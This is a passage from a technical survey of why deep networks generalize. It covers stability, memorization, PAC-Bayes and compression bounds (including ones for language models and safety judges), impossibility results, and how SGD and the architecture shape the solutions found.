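By the replace-one identity, the expected gap is the average change in loss at the replaced example, so increases and decreases cancel. When Summers and Dinneen flipped one bit, predictions changed on a tenth of the test images, but accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points. Nearly as many predictions went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

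An algorithm can be unstable and still have a small gap between training and test error. Suppose an artificial algorithm computes a checksum of the training set and uses it to pick one of two fixed classifiers. Replacing any example switches the classifier about half the time, so two runs on almost the same data can give completely different results. However, because there are only two possible outputs, the union bound limits the gap to 1.4 points at 95% confidence with 10,000 examples. Uniform convergence explains the small gap, but comparing individual runs would not.

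The definition of stability therefore has to specify how to treat the randomness in training. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) calls an algorithm stable if, with high probability, removing one training example changes the prediction at a new input only slightly. The two runs may share a random seed or use independent ones. For the ResNets above, the choice would make little difference, because changing one bit is about as disruptive as changing the seed. The definition of Hardt and colleagues removes this noise by averaging each network's loss over many seeds before comparing. The average prediction at a typical input could then be stable even if no single run is.

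Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, analyze predictions directly. They separate the directions in which training reduced the error on the training outputs from a "reservoir" of directions in which it didn't. They prove that errors left in the reservoir can't affect any test prediction, however far the weights have moved. In their experiment, the tangent kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, so the result isn't confined to the near-linear regime. But it applies only to errors that training leaves in place. For noise that the network has fitted, they rely on SGD's averaging over batches, and that part of the proof assumes a form of stability.

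### The limit set by wrong labels

Averaging over seeds doesn't rescue stability when labels are noisy. Suppose there are two classes, and every label, in training and in testing, is wrong independently with probability $p<1/2$. A network fits all the training labels. On a share $q$ of new inputs, its prediction differs from the true class. It disagrees with a new noisy label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability

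$$(1-q)\,p+q\,(1-p)=p+(1-2p)\,q.$$

The training error is zero, so this is also the generalization gap and therefore the on-average stability. The best possible classifier has $q=0$ and risk $p$, so the excess risk is $(1-2p)\,q$ and

$$\text{on-average stability}=p+\text{excess risk}.$$

With 20% wrong labels and $q=1\%$, the network's excess risk is only 0.6 points, but its on-average stability is 20.6 points. No stability bound on the gap can go below 20 points in this setting, even if the network classified new inputs perfectly, so stability can't explain why the excess risk is low. In linear regression, Koehler and colleagues' bound for predictors with zero training error can explain low excess risk, because it limits the population risk itself and approaches the noise level.

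A trained network may confine each wrong label to a small neighbourhood, so that replacing the example hardly affects predictions elsewhere. An explanation of low excess risk also has to show that those other predictions are right. The one-nearest-neighbour rule confines wrong labels in the same way, but its excess risk is high. With a fraction $p=20\%$ of labels wrong and unlimited data, it copies a wrong label 20% of the time. Its error on noisy labels is then $2p(1-p)=32\%$, which is 12 points above the best possible.

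With few wrong labels the limit is low, but the on-average stability of such a network still equals its test error.

### Rare examples that are worth memorizing

Fitting an isolated example can improve generalization. Feldman's 2020 paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?* considers data with many kinds of example, most of them rare. When a kind appears only once in the training set, an algorithm can't infer its label from the other examples. Let $\tau$ be the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman proves that an algorithm's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least $\tau$ times the number of these one-off examples it fails to fit.

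If the data has a long tail of rare kinds, $\tau$ is of order $1/n$. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and $\tau$ is half of $1/n$, or 0.00001. If 10,000 of the examples are each the only one of their kind, an algorithm that gets all of those kinds wrong loses at least 10 points of accuracy. An algorithm that fits these examples is more accurate but less stable, because it gets an example wrong once that example is removed from the training set. Noisy labels make stability an uninformative measure, and on long-tailed data, requiring stability would also lower accuracy.

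Feldman and Zhang tested the idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They define the memorization score of a training example as

$$\Pr[\text{network trained with it labels it correctly}]-\Pr[\text{network trained without it does}].$$

This is the removal version of stability at that example, with the 0-or-1 loss. Retraining many times without each example would take far too much computation. Instead, they trained 2,000 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, using a random 70% of the training set for each network. For each example, they could then compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

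On ImageNet, the comparison is between about 1,400 networks and 600, so the standard error of a score is at most about 2.4 points. The comparison averages over seeds, which cancels the effect of tiny disturbances. It can also measure how a training example affects any test image.

They looked for training examples with a memorization score of at least 0.25 that raised the chance of a correct answer on some test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images on ImageNet, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 35 on MNIST. The two images in a pair often looked very similar. Leaving out highly memorized examples also reduced test accuracy more than leaving out the same number of random ones, so the memorization was useful.

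At most 3.3% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images appear in one of these pairs. Averaged over seeds, a single memorized example therefore seldom has a large effect on a test image, and when it does, the effect often helps. This is the best evidence that trained networks are stable at typical inputs, although it leaves out effects smaller than 15 points.

### Networks of smallest norm

*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* proves a result about the predictions of the smallest-norm network that fits the data, without tracking its parameters. This network idealizes the outcome of very long training or of weight decay. It is stable if, with high probability, replacing one training example changes its output at a new input by at most a small $\epsilon$.

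The theorem has two conditions. The early layers must contain a stable sub-network, whose output is a single number that changes little when an example is replaced. The next weight matrix must be close to rank one, so that it passes on almost nothing except that number. The later layers have no bias terms, so they can only rescale the number, by one factor if it is positive and another if it is negative. The training labels shared by both datasets almost completely determine these factors. The number cannot be tiny, because the later layers would then need large weights to restore the output, which the small norm rules out.

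The guarantee is much weaker for the full network than for the sub-network. Suppose some network fits the data with a norm of at most $B$ in each layer. For a network with $L$ layers and an exactly rank-one matrix in layer $k$, the output can change by up to $1+8B^{2L-k+1}$ times the sub-network's number. With eight layers and $k=7$, that factor is 9 for $B=1$ but 462 for $B=1.5$.

A counterexample shows why the rank matters. The training set has two points, $(\tfrac12,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,\tfrac1{10})$ with label $-1$. Replacing the first point with $(\tfrac14,0)$ doubles the network's slope along the first axis, which raises the output at $(\tfrac12,0)$ from 1 to 2. The sub-network doesn't change, because it depends only on the second coordinate, and the predicted class doesn't change either. The example also can't extend to large samples from the same distribution, because a network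 without bias terms must give $(\tfrac12,0)$ twice the output of $(\tfrac14,0)$, so it can't fit the label 1 at both.

Neither condition is easy to guarantee. The theorem assumes that a stable sub-network exists. A known result guarantees a nearly rank-one layer only in very deep networks. For data that a three-layer network can fit with $B=1.5$, it takes about 122 layers to bring the paper's measure of rank within 1% of its minimum.

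In the accompanying experiments, much shallower networks, with eight layers, had the right structure. They were trained on MNIST, with the digits in two groups, and on FashionMNIST. As the training sets grew, the weight matrices came closer to rank one, and the predictions and the sub-networks' outputs became more stable at similar rates. The experiments compared networks trained from the same starting weights on entirely different images. This is a harder test than replacing one image, because at a new input the mean squared change from replacing one example can't exceed the change from replacing all of them. However, these are easy tasks with clean labels, and the theorem is informative only if $B$ stays bounded as the training set grows, which rules out random labels.

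## Bounds computed for real networks

Norm-based bounds are far above 1 for deep networks trained in the ordinary way. The first bounds below 1 for overparameterized networks used PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

### A union bound with unequal shares

The union bound for $N$ functions gives each function the same share, $\delta/N$, of the total failure probability $\delta$. The shares don't have to be equal. Choose a probability distribution $P$ over functions before seeing the data, called the prior, and give each function $h$ the share $\delta P(h)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function then satisfies

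$$R(h)-R_S(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound is small for functions that the prior favours and large for the rest.

Networks with real-valued weights need one more step, because a continuous prior gives any single weight vector probability zero. PAC-Bayes therefore bounds the risk of a randomized network, which draws new weights from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. This distribution is called the posterior, and it can depend on the training data in any way. Its cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior,

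$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)},$$

which is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged. Write $R(Q)$ and $R_S(Q)$ for the average risks of networks drawn from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$R(Q)\le R_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean $w_0$ and variance $\lambda$, and the posterior has mean $w$ and variance $s$. The weight then contributes

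$$\frac12\Big[\frac{s}{\lambda}-1-\ln\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{(w-w_0)^2}{\lambda}\Big].$$

A weight whose posterior mean stays at $w_0$ adds nothing to the KL divergence if its standard deviation matches the prior's, and 1.8 if its standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's. The bound is therefore small if training ends in a wide region of weights that all fit the data, which is one version of the idea that flat minima generalize well.

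### The first bounds below 1

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained ReLU networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They centred the prior on the random initialization. They ran another 200,000 optimization steps from the SGD solution to find the posterior with the lowest bound.

For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the KL divergence was 5,144 and the randomized network's training error was 2.8%. With $\delta=0.025$, the formula above gives

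$$0.028+\sqrt{\frac{5144+14.6}{2\times54{,}999}}\approx0.245.$$

A sharper form of the theorem, which uses the low training error, lowers the bound to 16.1%. The network has 471,000 parameters, so each adds only about 0.011 to the KL divergence on average.

Across six architectures, the bounds on test error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the randomized networks' actual test errors were 3.2% to 3.5%. On random labels, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous, as it should be. The bound also got looser as the networks got wider, although test error hardly changed.

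These bounds are for the randomized network. The theorem doesn't cover the network that SGD produced, which had a test error between 1.3% and 1.8%. Dziugaite and Roy say that going back to a deterministic network may require additional structure.

### Counting the bits of a compressed network

The first formula in this section applies directly to a single network if it has a short description. A prior that gives probability about $2^{-\ell}$ to a network whose code is $\ell$ bits long makes $\ln(1/P(h))$ about $0.69\,\ell$. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used this to bound the error of compressed ImageNet classifiers at 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

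Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further. They trained only a few coordinates $v$ of the weights,

$$w=w_0+Mv,$$

where $w_0$ is the random initialization and $M$ is a fixed random matrix. Both exist before training, so only $v$ has to be described. They rounded its entries to a small set of learned values and encoded the result. Using more coordinates lowers the training error but lengthens the code, and they chose the number separately for each dataset.

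| Dataset | Guessing | Bound, prior fixed in advance | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the last column look much better but explain less. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on it and computed the bound on the remaining examples. The KL divergence from that prior was then almost zero, so the bound was essentially Hoeffding's inequality on a held-out set, which doesn't explain why the first stage of training generalized.

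The third column does constrain the whole of training. The best MNIST network compressed to only 0.38 kilobytes. With random labels, every bound was 100%, because any code long enough to fit the labels was longer than the training data. Shuffling the pixels of the CIFAR-10 images made convolutional networks much less compressible and removed their advantage over fully connected ones, which matches how the two kinds of network generalize. However, the bounds are lower for smaller networks, and in practice larger ones tend to generalize better.

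These bounds all apply to the compressed network, which can be much less accurate than an ordinary one. The code for the compressed ImageNet network was 46.3 kilobytes long. That size and the bound together imply that the network misclassifies roughly three quarters of its training images.

Zhang and Louis (2025) make this their main objection in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. In their experiments, the compressed network's training error was large and rose with the number of examples until it was close to its test error. The KL term hardly changed with the amount of data, or between MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that such a bound mostly measures the quality of the compression. The KL term may have changed so little partly because the number of coordinates was fixed, whereas Lotfi and colleagues adapt that number to the dataset. But the high training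 error does distinguish the compressed network from the networks whose generalization needs explaining, which fit almost all of their training data.

### Language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. Its method, SubLoRA, combines a random subspace with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. LoRA alone gave a vacuous bound on how often the model's top guess for the next token is wrong. The SubLoRA bounds treat each document as one example, so the number of examples $n$ is small and extreme compression is necessary. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token as an example instead.

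More recent work bounds only the last stage of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) encodes the difference between the final model and its pretrained checkpoint. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do the same for models that judge whether a chatbot's response is safe. In one setting, they adapt a judge with 8 billion parameters by training a single number in each of its 32 layers and rounding it to two bits. Sharing one scale across all the layers, instead of storing a separate one for each, shortens the description from 576 bits to 80.

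If the judge misclassifies 10% of 10,000 training examples, the theorem bounds its error, at 95% confidence, at 20.8% with the longer description and 14.0% with the shorter one. The shared scale gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of five base models, four datasets and two losses.

The bound applies to the judge in the rounded form that would be deployed, so here the compressed network is also the one of interest. But because the base model is part of the prior, the bound shows that an 80-bit adjustment can't overfit much and doesn't explain why the 8 billion pretrained parameters work.

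### Bounding the original network

*Bound to Disagree* derives an error bound for the unmodified network by comparing it with a compressed one. For example, if the compressed network has an error of at most 12%, and the two networks give different answers on at most 3% of new inputs, then the original has an error of at most 15%. Estimating the disagreement requires only unlabelled data. The method works for any pair of networks, and the paper's experiments include an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 on product reviews.

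This approach uses the surrogate argument of Negrea and colleagues but replaces a proof with a measurement. The bound does not depend on the complexity of the original network. The evidence that the original network behaves well on new inputs comes from the unlabelled data, so the bound is a useful guarantee but explains only why the surrogate generalizes.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) attempts to bound a network's generalization error without using a surrogate. Its bound partitions the input space, and *Bound to Disagree* classifies bounds of this type as vacuous.

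### Where PAC-Bayes belongs

Nagarajan and Kolter group PAC-Bayes with uniform convergence, and their negative result covers the standard forms of PAC-Bayes for a single network. Lotfi and colleagues distinguish the two because a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the network that training finds, not on the whole class of networks. Zhang and Louis describe PAC-Bayes as a way to make the dependence on the algorithm explicit.

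The proof supports classifying PAC-Bayes as a form of uniform convergence in which the allowed gap varies from function to function. The theorem holds for every posterior at once, and for a countable class it is a union bound. It does not depend on how the optimizer would have behaved on other data, which is what stability measures. The algorithm affects the bound only through the network it returns, as in a norm-based bound evaluated at the trained weights.

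### Certifying stability for one dataset

A stability bound requires a limit on how much the trained model could change, and proofs usually derive this limit from worst-case constants. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) instead computes it for a particular dataset and training run.

Abstract Gradient Training keeps an interval for every weight instead of a single value. At each step, it calculates the smallest and largest possible updates if any $k$ of the $n$ training examples were replaced with arbitrary data, and widens the intervals accordingly. The final intervals contain every weight vector that training could reach after $k$ replacements.

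Clipping the gradients keeps the intervals small. With 500 examples, a step size of 0.05 and each example's gradient clipped at 0.1, replacing one example directly shifts a weight by at most 0.00002 per step. But the shifted weights also change the gradients of all the other examples, so the intervals must be wide enough to cover this effect at every later step.

Passing a test example through the network with these intervals gives a lowest and a highest possible loss. The difference between them limits how much any replacement can change the loss at that example. Averaging this difference over a separate validation set bounds the stability $\epsilon(S)$ of training on the observed dataset $S$.

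A small $\epsilon(S)$ on one dataset doesn't bound the expected gap, because other datasets from the same distribution might be less stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore borrow a smoothing method from differential privacy. They define

$$B(S)=\sup_{S'}\;\epsilon(S')\,e^{-b\,d(S,S')},$$

where $d(S,S')$ is the number of examples that differ and $b>0$ is a constant. Replacing one example changes $B$ by a factor of at most $e^{b}$, so the logarithm of $B$ satisfies the condition for McDiarmid's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the observed dataset,

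$$\text{expected gap}\le B(S)\,\exp\Big(b\sqrt{\tfrac n2\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\tfrac{n b^2}{8}\Big).$$

With $b=1/\sqrt n$ and 95% confidence, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for every $n$.

Smoothing also deals with the random-label objection to uniform stability. A dataset that differs from the observed one in all 500 examples has a weight of $e^{-22}$, or about $2\times10^{-10}$, so instability on random labels hardly affects the bound. But datasets with about 22 differences still have a weight of $1/e$, so the intervals have to stay narrow when that many examples change together.

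Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on four kinds of task:

| Task | Trained network | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Halfmoons, two interlocking crescents of points | Small network, 16 hidden units | 25 to 3,200 |
| MNIST, odd or even | 4 to 32 hidden units on 50 summary features | 500 |
| ImageNet, animals or not (ten classes) | Head with 1 to 5 hidden layers on a frozen ResNet-18 | 500 |
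| Hate speech on Twitter | Head with 16 hidden units on a frozen language model | 500 |

In all four, the certified bounds on the cross-entropy gap were orders of magnitude tighter than the analytical bounds of Hardt and colleagues. They were comparable with versions of older bounds that estimate the unknown constants numerically. Those estimates can't be trusted, because on halfmoons the one based on Kuzborskij and Lampert's theorem repeatedly fell below the true gap. In the same experiment, the least stable test point was usually far from any data, which shows why a worst case over test points is so pessimistic.

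The bound applies to the trained network without randomization or compression, but it limits the gap averaged over training sets. A version for the observed training set multiplies the largest certified change in loss by about 56 when $n=500$, and that change has to account for replacing every example.

The certified bounds also loosen as networks get deeper and training gets longer. Better verification could tighten them, but the intervals would still have to contain all the weights that training can reach, and in ordinary deep networks even a one-bit change can lead training to a different solution. Small heads trained for at most 1,000 steps on frozen features avoid most of this problem, but bounds on these heads don't explain why the features generalize.

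### Do the measures follow the gap?

A bound that is far too large could still help identify what affects generalization if it rose and fell with the actual gap. Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020) by training over 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and checking whether more than 40 measures ranked them correctly by gap. As *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) recounts, many measures that appear in generalization bounds were negatively correlated with generalization.

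A measure that usually has the right trend can still depend on details irrelevant to generalization. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and computed its path norm, which adds up products of weights along every path through the network. With SGD, the norm started at about $10^5$ on small training sets and fell as the data grew. Switching the optimizer to Adam at the same step size lowered the norm to around 0.1, and cutting Adam's step size by a factor of ten raised it to between $10^5$ and $10^6$, but test error barely changed.

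A PAC-Bayes measure based on distance from the origin, often considered one of the most reliable, was less sensitive to these settings. But it had almost the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on them were very different.

The measure that did best in their tests uses the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training labels. It gave non-vacuous bounds on two-class versions of the three datasets and ranked the datasets correctly. However, the bound applies to a randomized classifier, and Zhang and Louis approximate the probability with an infinitely wide network, so the bound can't reflect the optimizer or any features learned in training.

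### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that some of this looseness is unavoidable. They consider any estimate of the population risk that uses only the training set, the trained function and the function class. Suppose the class has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, which overparameterized networks easily satisfy. Then no estimate can be accurate to within

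$$\frac{d-n}{4d}$$

for every algorithm and every distribution that some function in the class fits perfectly (leaving out a term that vanishes for large $d$). This is 12.5 points at $n=d/2$ and approaches 25 points when $d$ is much larger than $n$.

Two different situations can produce the same training set and the same trained function $h$. In one, the algorithm always picks $h$, and $h$ is the true labelling, so the risk is zero. In the other, the algorithm picks $h$ at random from the functions that fit the training set. If the inputs are spread evenly over $d$ points that the class can label in every way, $h$ is then wrong on about half of the unseen points, so its risk is about $(d-n)/(2d)$. An estimate that gives the same value in both situations must be off by at least half of that risk in one of them. Such an estimate fails either for about half of all combinations of algorithm and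 labelling or in the simple case where $h$ is correct.

A stability bound also uses the algorithm, which would distinguish these two situations. A second theorem covers estimates that have a full description of the algorithm as well as the training set. It starts from a finite collection of $T$ distributions, each with a true labelling in the class, divided into groups of $T_0$ and $T_1$. There are two conditions:

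- On a distribution drawn at random from the whole collection, no algorithm has risk below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\beta$ or more.
- Training sets from the two groups look partly alike. Their total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap, is at most $1-\gamma$.

If an algorithm reaches risk below $\epsilon$ on the first group with probability at least $1-\delta$, then every estimate of its risk is off by more than $(\alpha-\epsilon)/2$ with probability at least

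$$\eta=\frac12\Big[\gamma-1+\beta\,\frac{T}{T_1}-\delta\Big(1+\frac{T_0}{T_1}\Big)\Big].$$

An algorithm that does well on the first group has to do badly somewhere in the second, and it may be impossible to tell from the training set which group it came from. Gastpar and colleagues show this for parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd. Any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs. If an algorithm prefers certain parities when they fit the data, and there are fewer training examples than input bits, every estimate of its risk is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 14%. The result isn't confined to artificial algorithms, because some network designs can provably learn suitable parities with SGD.

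Uniform stability depends only on the algorithm, so a bound based on it can't be tight on every distribution if the algorithm learns well in this sense. The theorem doesn't rule out a tight bound for SGD on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which distributions a bound is meant for, or assuming something about the algorithm that excludes the bad cases. On-average stability depends on the distribution too, and by the replace-one identity it equals the expected generalization gap. But computing it requires knowing more about the distribution than the training set alone provides.

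## Does the optimizer matter, or the set of good solutions?

A large network can fit its training set in many ways, and some of them predict new data badly. In explanations based on stability and in those based on uniform convergence, the optimizer can be the reason training avoids the bad fits. But if most networks that fit the data also generalize, almost any way of finding one would work. Researchers have tested this by removing random batches from training, and by removing gradients.

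### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, first with SGD and then with updates computed from all 50,000 images. They added their changes to full-batch training one at a time:

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
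| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes, new step sizes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also clipping the gradient's length at 0.25 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-point gap between full-batch training and SGD. With these changes, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, so most of the original gap came from poor optimization.

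The penalty targets the remaining two points. Earlier analyses had found that SGD with step size $\eta$ and $m$ batches per epoch approximately minimizes

$$R_S(w)+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\nabla R_j(w)\|^2,$$

where $R_j$ is the average loss on batch $j$. Geiping and colleagues added the second term explicitly, using fixed blocks of 32 images. It penalizes weights at which the blocks have large gradients that happen to cancel. If every block's gradient is close to zero, the weights are still nearly optimal after one block is removed. This resembles stability, although a small gradient doesn't limit how far retraining would move the weights. Adding the same penalty to SGD made almost no difference (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already has this bias.

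Random crops and flips of the images still added noise, so Geiping and colleagues fixed ten altered copies of each image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy with no randomness after initialization, and SGD reached 95.20% on the same copies.

So good generalization on CIFAR-10 doesn't require random batches. The optimizer may still matter, because training used gradients and the penalty imitated part of SGD's bias. The penalty also depends on more than the average loss, so the worst-case lower bounds for full-batch methods don't apply here.

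### Guessing the weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) removed the gradients too in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their simplest method, Guess & Check, draws every weight at random between $-1$ and 1, keeps the network if it classifies the whole training set correctly, and otherwise draws again. They proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that don't.

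The method is practical only for tiny training sets, because a random function fits $n$ two-class labels with probability $2^{-n}$, or one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. Chiang and colleagues therefore used 2 to 32 examples from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The model was LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters. It is overparameterized for the task and can fit the training examples while misclassifying all 10,000 test examples.

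The guessed networks did much better than linear models. They did about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights to a common size. Without this matching, SGD did much better, because most guessed networks had higher losses. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that change the weights bit by bit without gradients. The networks found this way also generalized about as well as SGD-trained ones, but these searches don't sample evenly from the networks that fit the training data, so they don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

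Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had handicapped SGD. Weights between $-1$ and 1 make the network's outputs large. As soon as the predictions are right, the loss and its gradient almost vanish, and SGD stops improving the margins. The scale doesn't affect guessing, since multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method to tell zeros from sevens, using 16 examples:

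| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess & Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between $-1$ and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Guessing is far better than chance, so the architecture alone favours useful functions. But standard SGD cuts the error from 17.2% to 3.7%, so the optimizer also matters a great deal. SGD was still more accurate when Peleg and Hein stopped it early, at losses comparable to those of guessed networks. Widening the networks improved SGD but hardly affected guessing. Adding depth made both worse to a similar degree, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture.

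### When a typical fit generalizes

A short calculation shows when guessing must work. Let $p$ be the probability that random weights give every input its true label. A network with error rate above $\epsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$, while a guess fits them with probability at least $p$. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{the accepted network has error above }\epsilon]\le\frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{p}.$$

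If the probability $p$ that randomly drawn weights fit the training data is one in a billion, 1,000 examples limit the error to 2.4% at 95% confidence. With random labels, such weights fit $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$ on average. Substituting this for $p$ gives an error bound of at least 69%, which is useless for two classes. The argument is related to PAC-Bayes, with the distribution of random weights as the prior, and does not depend on gradients or stability.

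The remaining step is to show that $p$ isn't too small, and Buzaglo and colleagues made progress on it in 2024. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* summarizes their result as showing that functions a narrow network can compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. If a narrow network can produce the true labels, $p$ can therefore be much larger than the wide network's parameter count suggests.

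In other models, width hurts Guess & Check. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorization, where the learner represents an unknown matrix as a product of weight matrices and fits a limited set of measurements of it. They proved that Guess & Check gets worse as the factors get wider, and described this as the first case where it is provably worse than gradient descent. The reason is easiest to see when the measurements are individual entries. Each entry of a product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, so the entries become nearly independent, and fitting some of them gives almost no information about the rest. Greater depth improved Guess & Check in this model, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found for images.

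The amount of data also matters. For fixed $p$, the bound on a guessed network's error falls as $1/n$, which leaves less room for an optimizer to do better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared gradient learning with random sampling in binary networks, using a sampling method from physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient learning generally shrank as the training set grew. They suggest that earlier experiments disagreed about the volume hypothesis because their training sets differed in size.

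Typical fits are not guaranteed to be good, since Burla and Livni constructed a convex problem where the only minimizer overfits and SGD still learns. For networks trained on images, the evidence suggests that the architecture makes good fits common and that SGD finds better ones than a random draw would, at least when data are scarce.

### Where gradient descent can settle

GD's step size $\eta$ is one way it selects among fits. Take a minimum where the loss along some direction is a parabola with curvature $a$. At distance $u$ the gradient is $au$, so each step multiplies the distance by $1-\eta a$, the same factor as for two runs on a parabola. GD stays near the minimum only if this factor lies between $-1$ and 1, which means $a\le2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the distance by $-0.9$, and GD converges. At 21, each step multiplies it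 by $-1.1$, and a distance of 0.001 grows to 0.12 after 50 steps.

With many parameters, the loss near a smooth minimum is roughly a sum of parabolas along perpendicular directions. GD can settle at the minimum only if the largest curvature, $\lambda_{\max}$, is at most $2/\eta$, in which case the minimum is called stable. This stability depends on the shape of the loss on one training set, not on the effect of replacing an example. The limit matters in practice because $\lambda_{\max}$ often rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then hovers there.

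Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, worked out what the limit implies for a network with one hidden layer and a single number $x$ as input. The network computes a function $f$ made of straight pieces, with at most one bend for each hidden unit. For half the squared error, the matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2R_S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla^2f(x_i),$$

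where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. A sharp bend requires large weights. A small change to those weights then changes the predictions for all the examples on one side of the bend, so the first sum is large. The second sum is small if the errors are small. For inputs between $-b$ and $b$, with $b\ge1$, Qiao and colleagues deduce that every stable minimum satisfies

$$\int_{-b}^{b}|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\le\frac1\eta-\frac12+b\sqrt{2R_S}.$$

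Without the weight $g$, the integral would be the sum of the sizes of the changes in slope at all the bends. The function $|x|$ has one bend and gives 2, while a zigzag that switches ten times between slopes of 5 and $-5$ gives 100. With larger steps, GD can therefore settle only on functions with fewer or gentler bends. The number of hidden units doesn't appear in the bound.

The weight $g$ depends on how many training inputs lie beyond the bend and how far away they are. For inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, it is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at $x=0.9$, so a bend at $x=0.9$ gets about 1/800 of the weight of one at the centre.

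Qiao and colleagues then apply uniform convergence to the functions that satisfy the limit, on an interval away from the edges. For evenly spread inputs and large $n$, the middle two thirds will do. A finite list whose logarithm is of order $\epsilon^{-1/2}$ contains an approximation to within $\epsilon$ of every such function. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the gap is at most of order

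$$\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon^{-1/4}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Choosing $\epsilon=n^{-2/5}$ gives the best bound, which is also of order $n^{-2/5}$. For 10,000 examples, this is about 0.025 if we ignore constants and logarithms. The step size determines the class of functions, and uniform convergence bounds the generalization gap for every function in it, so this account uses both ideas.

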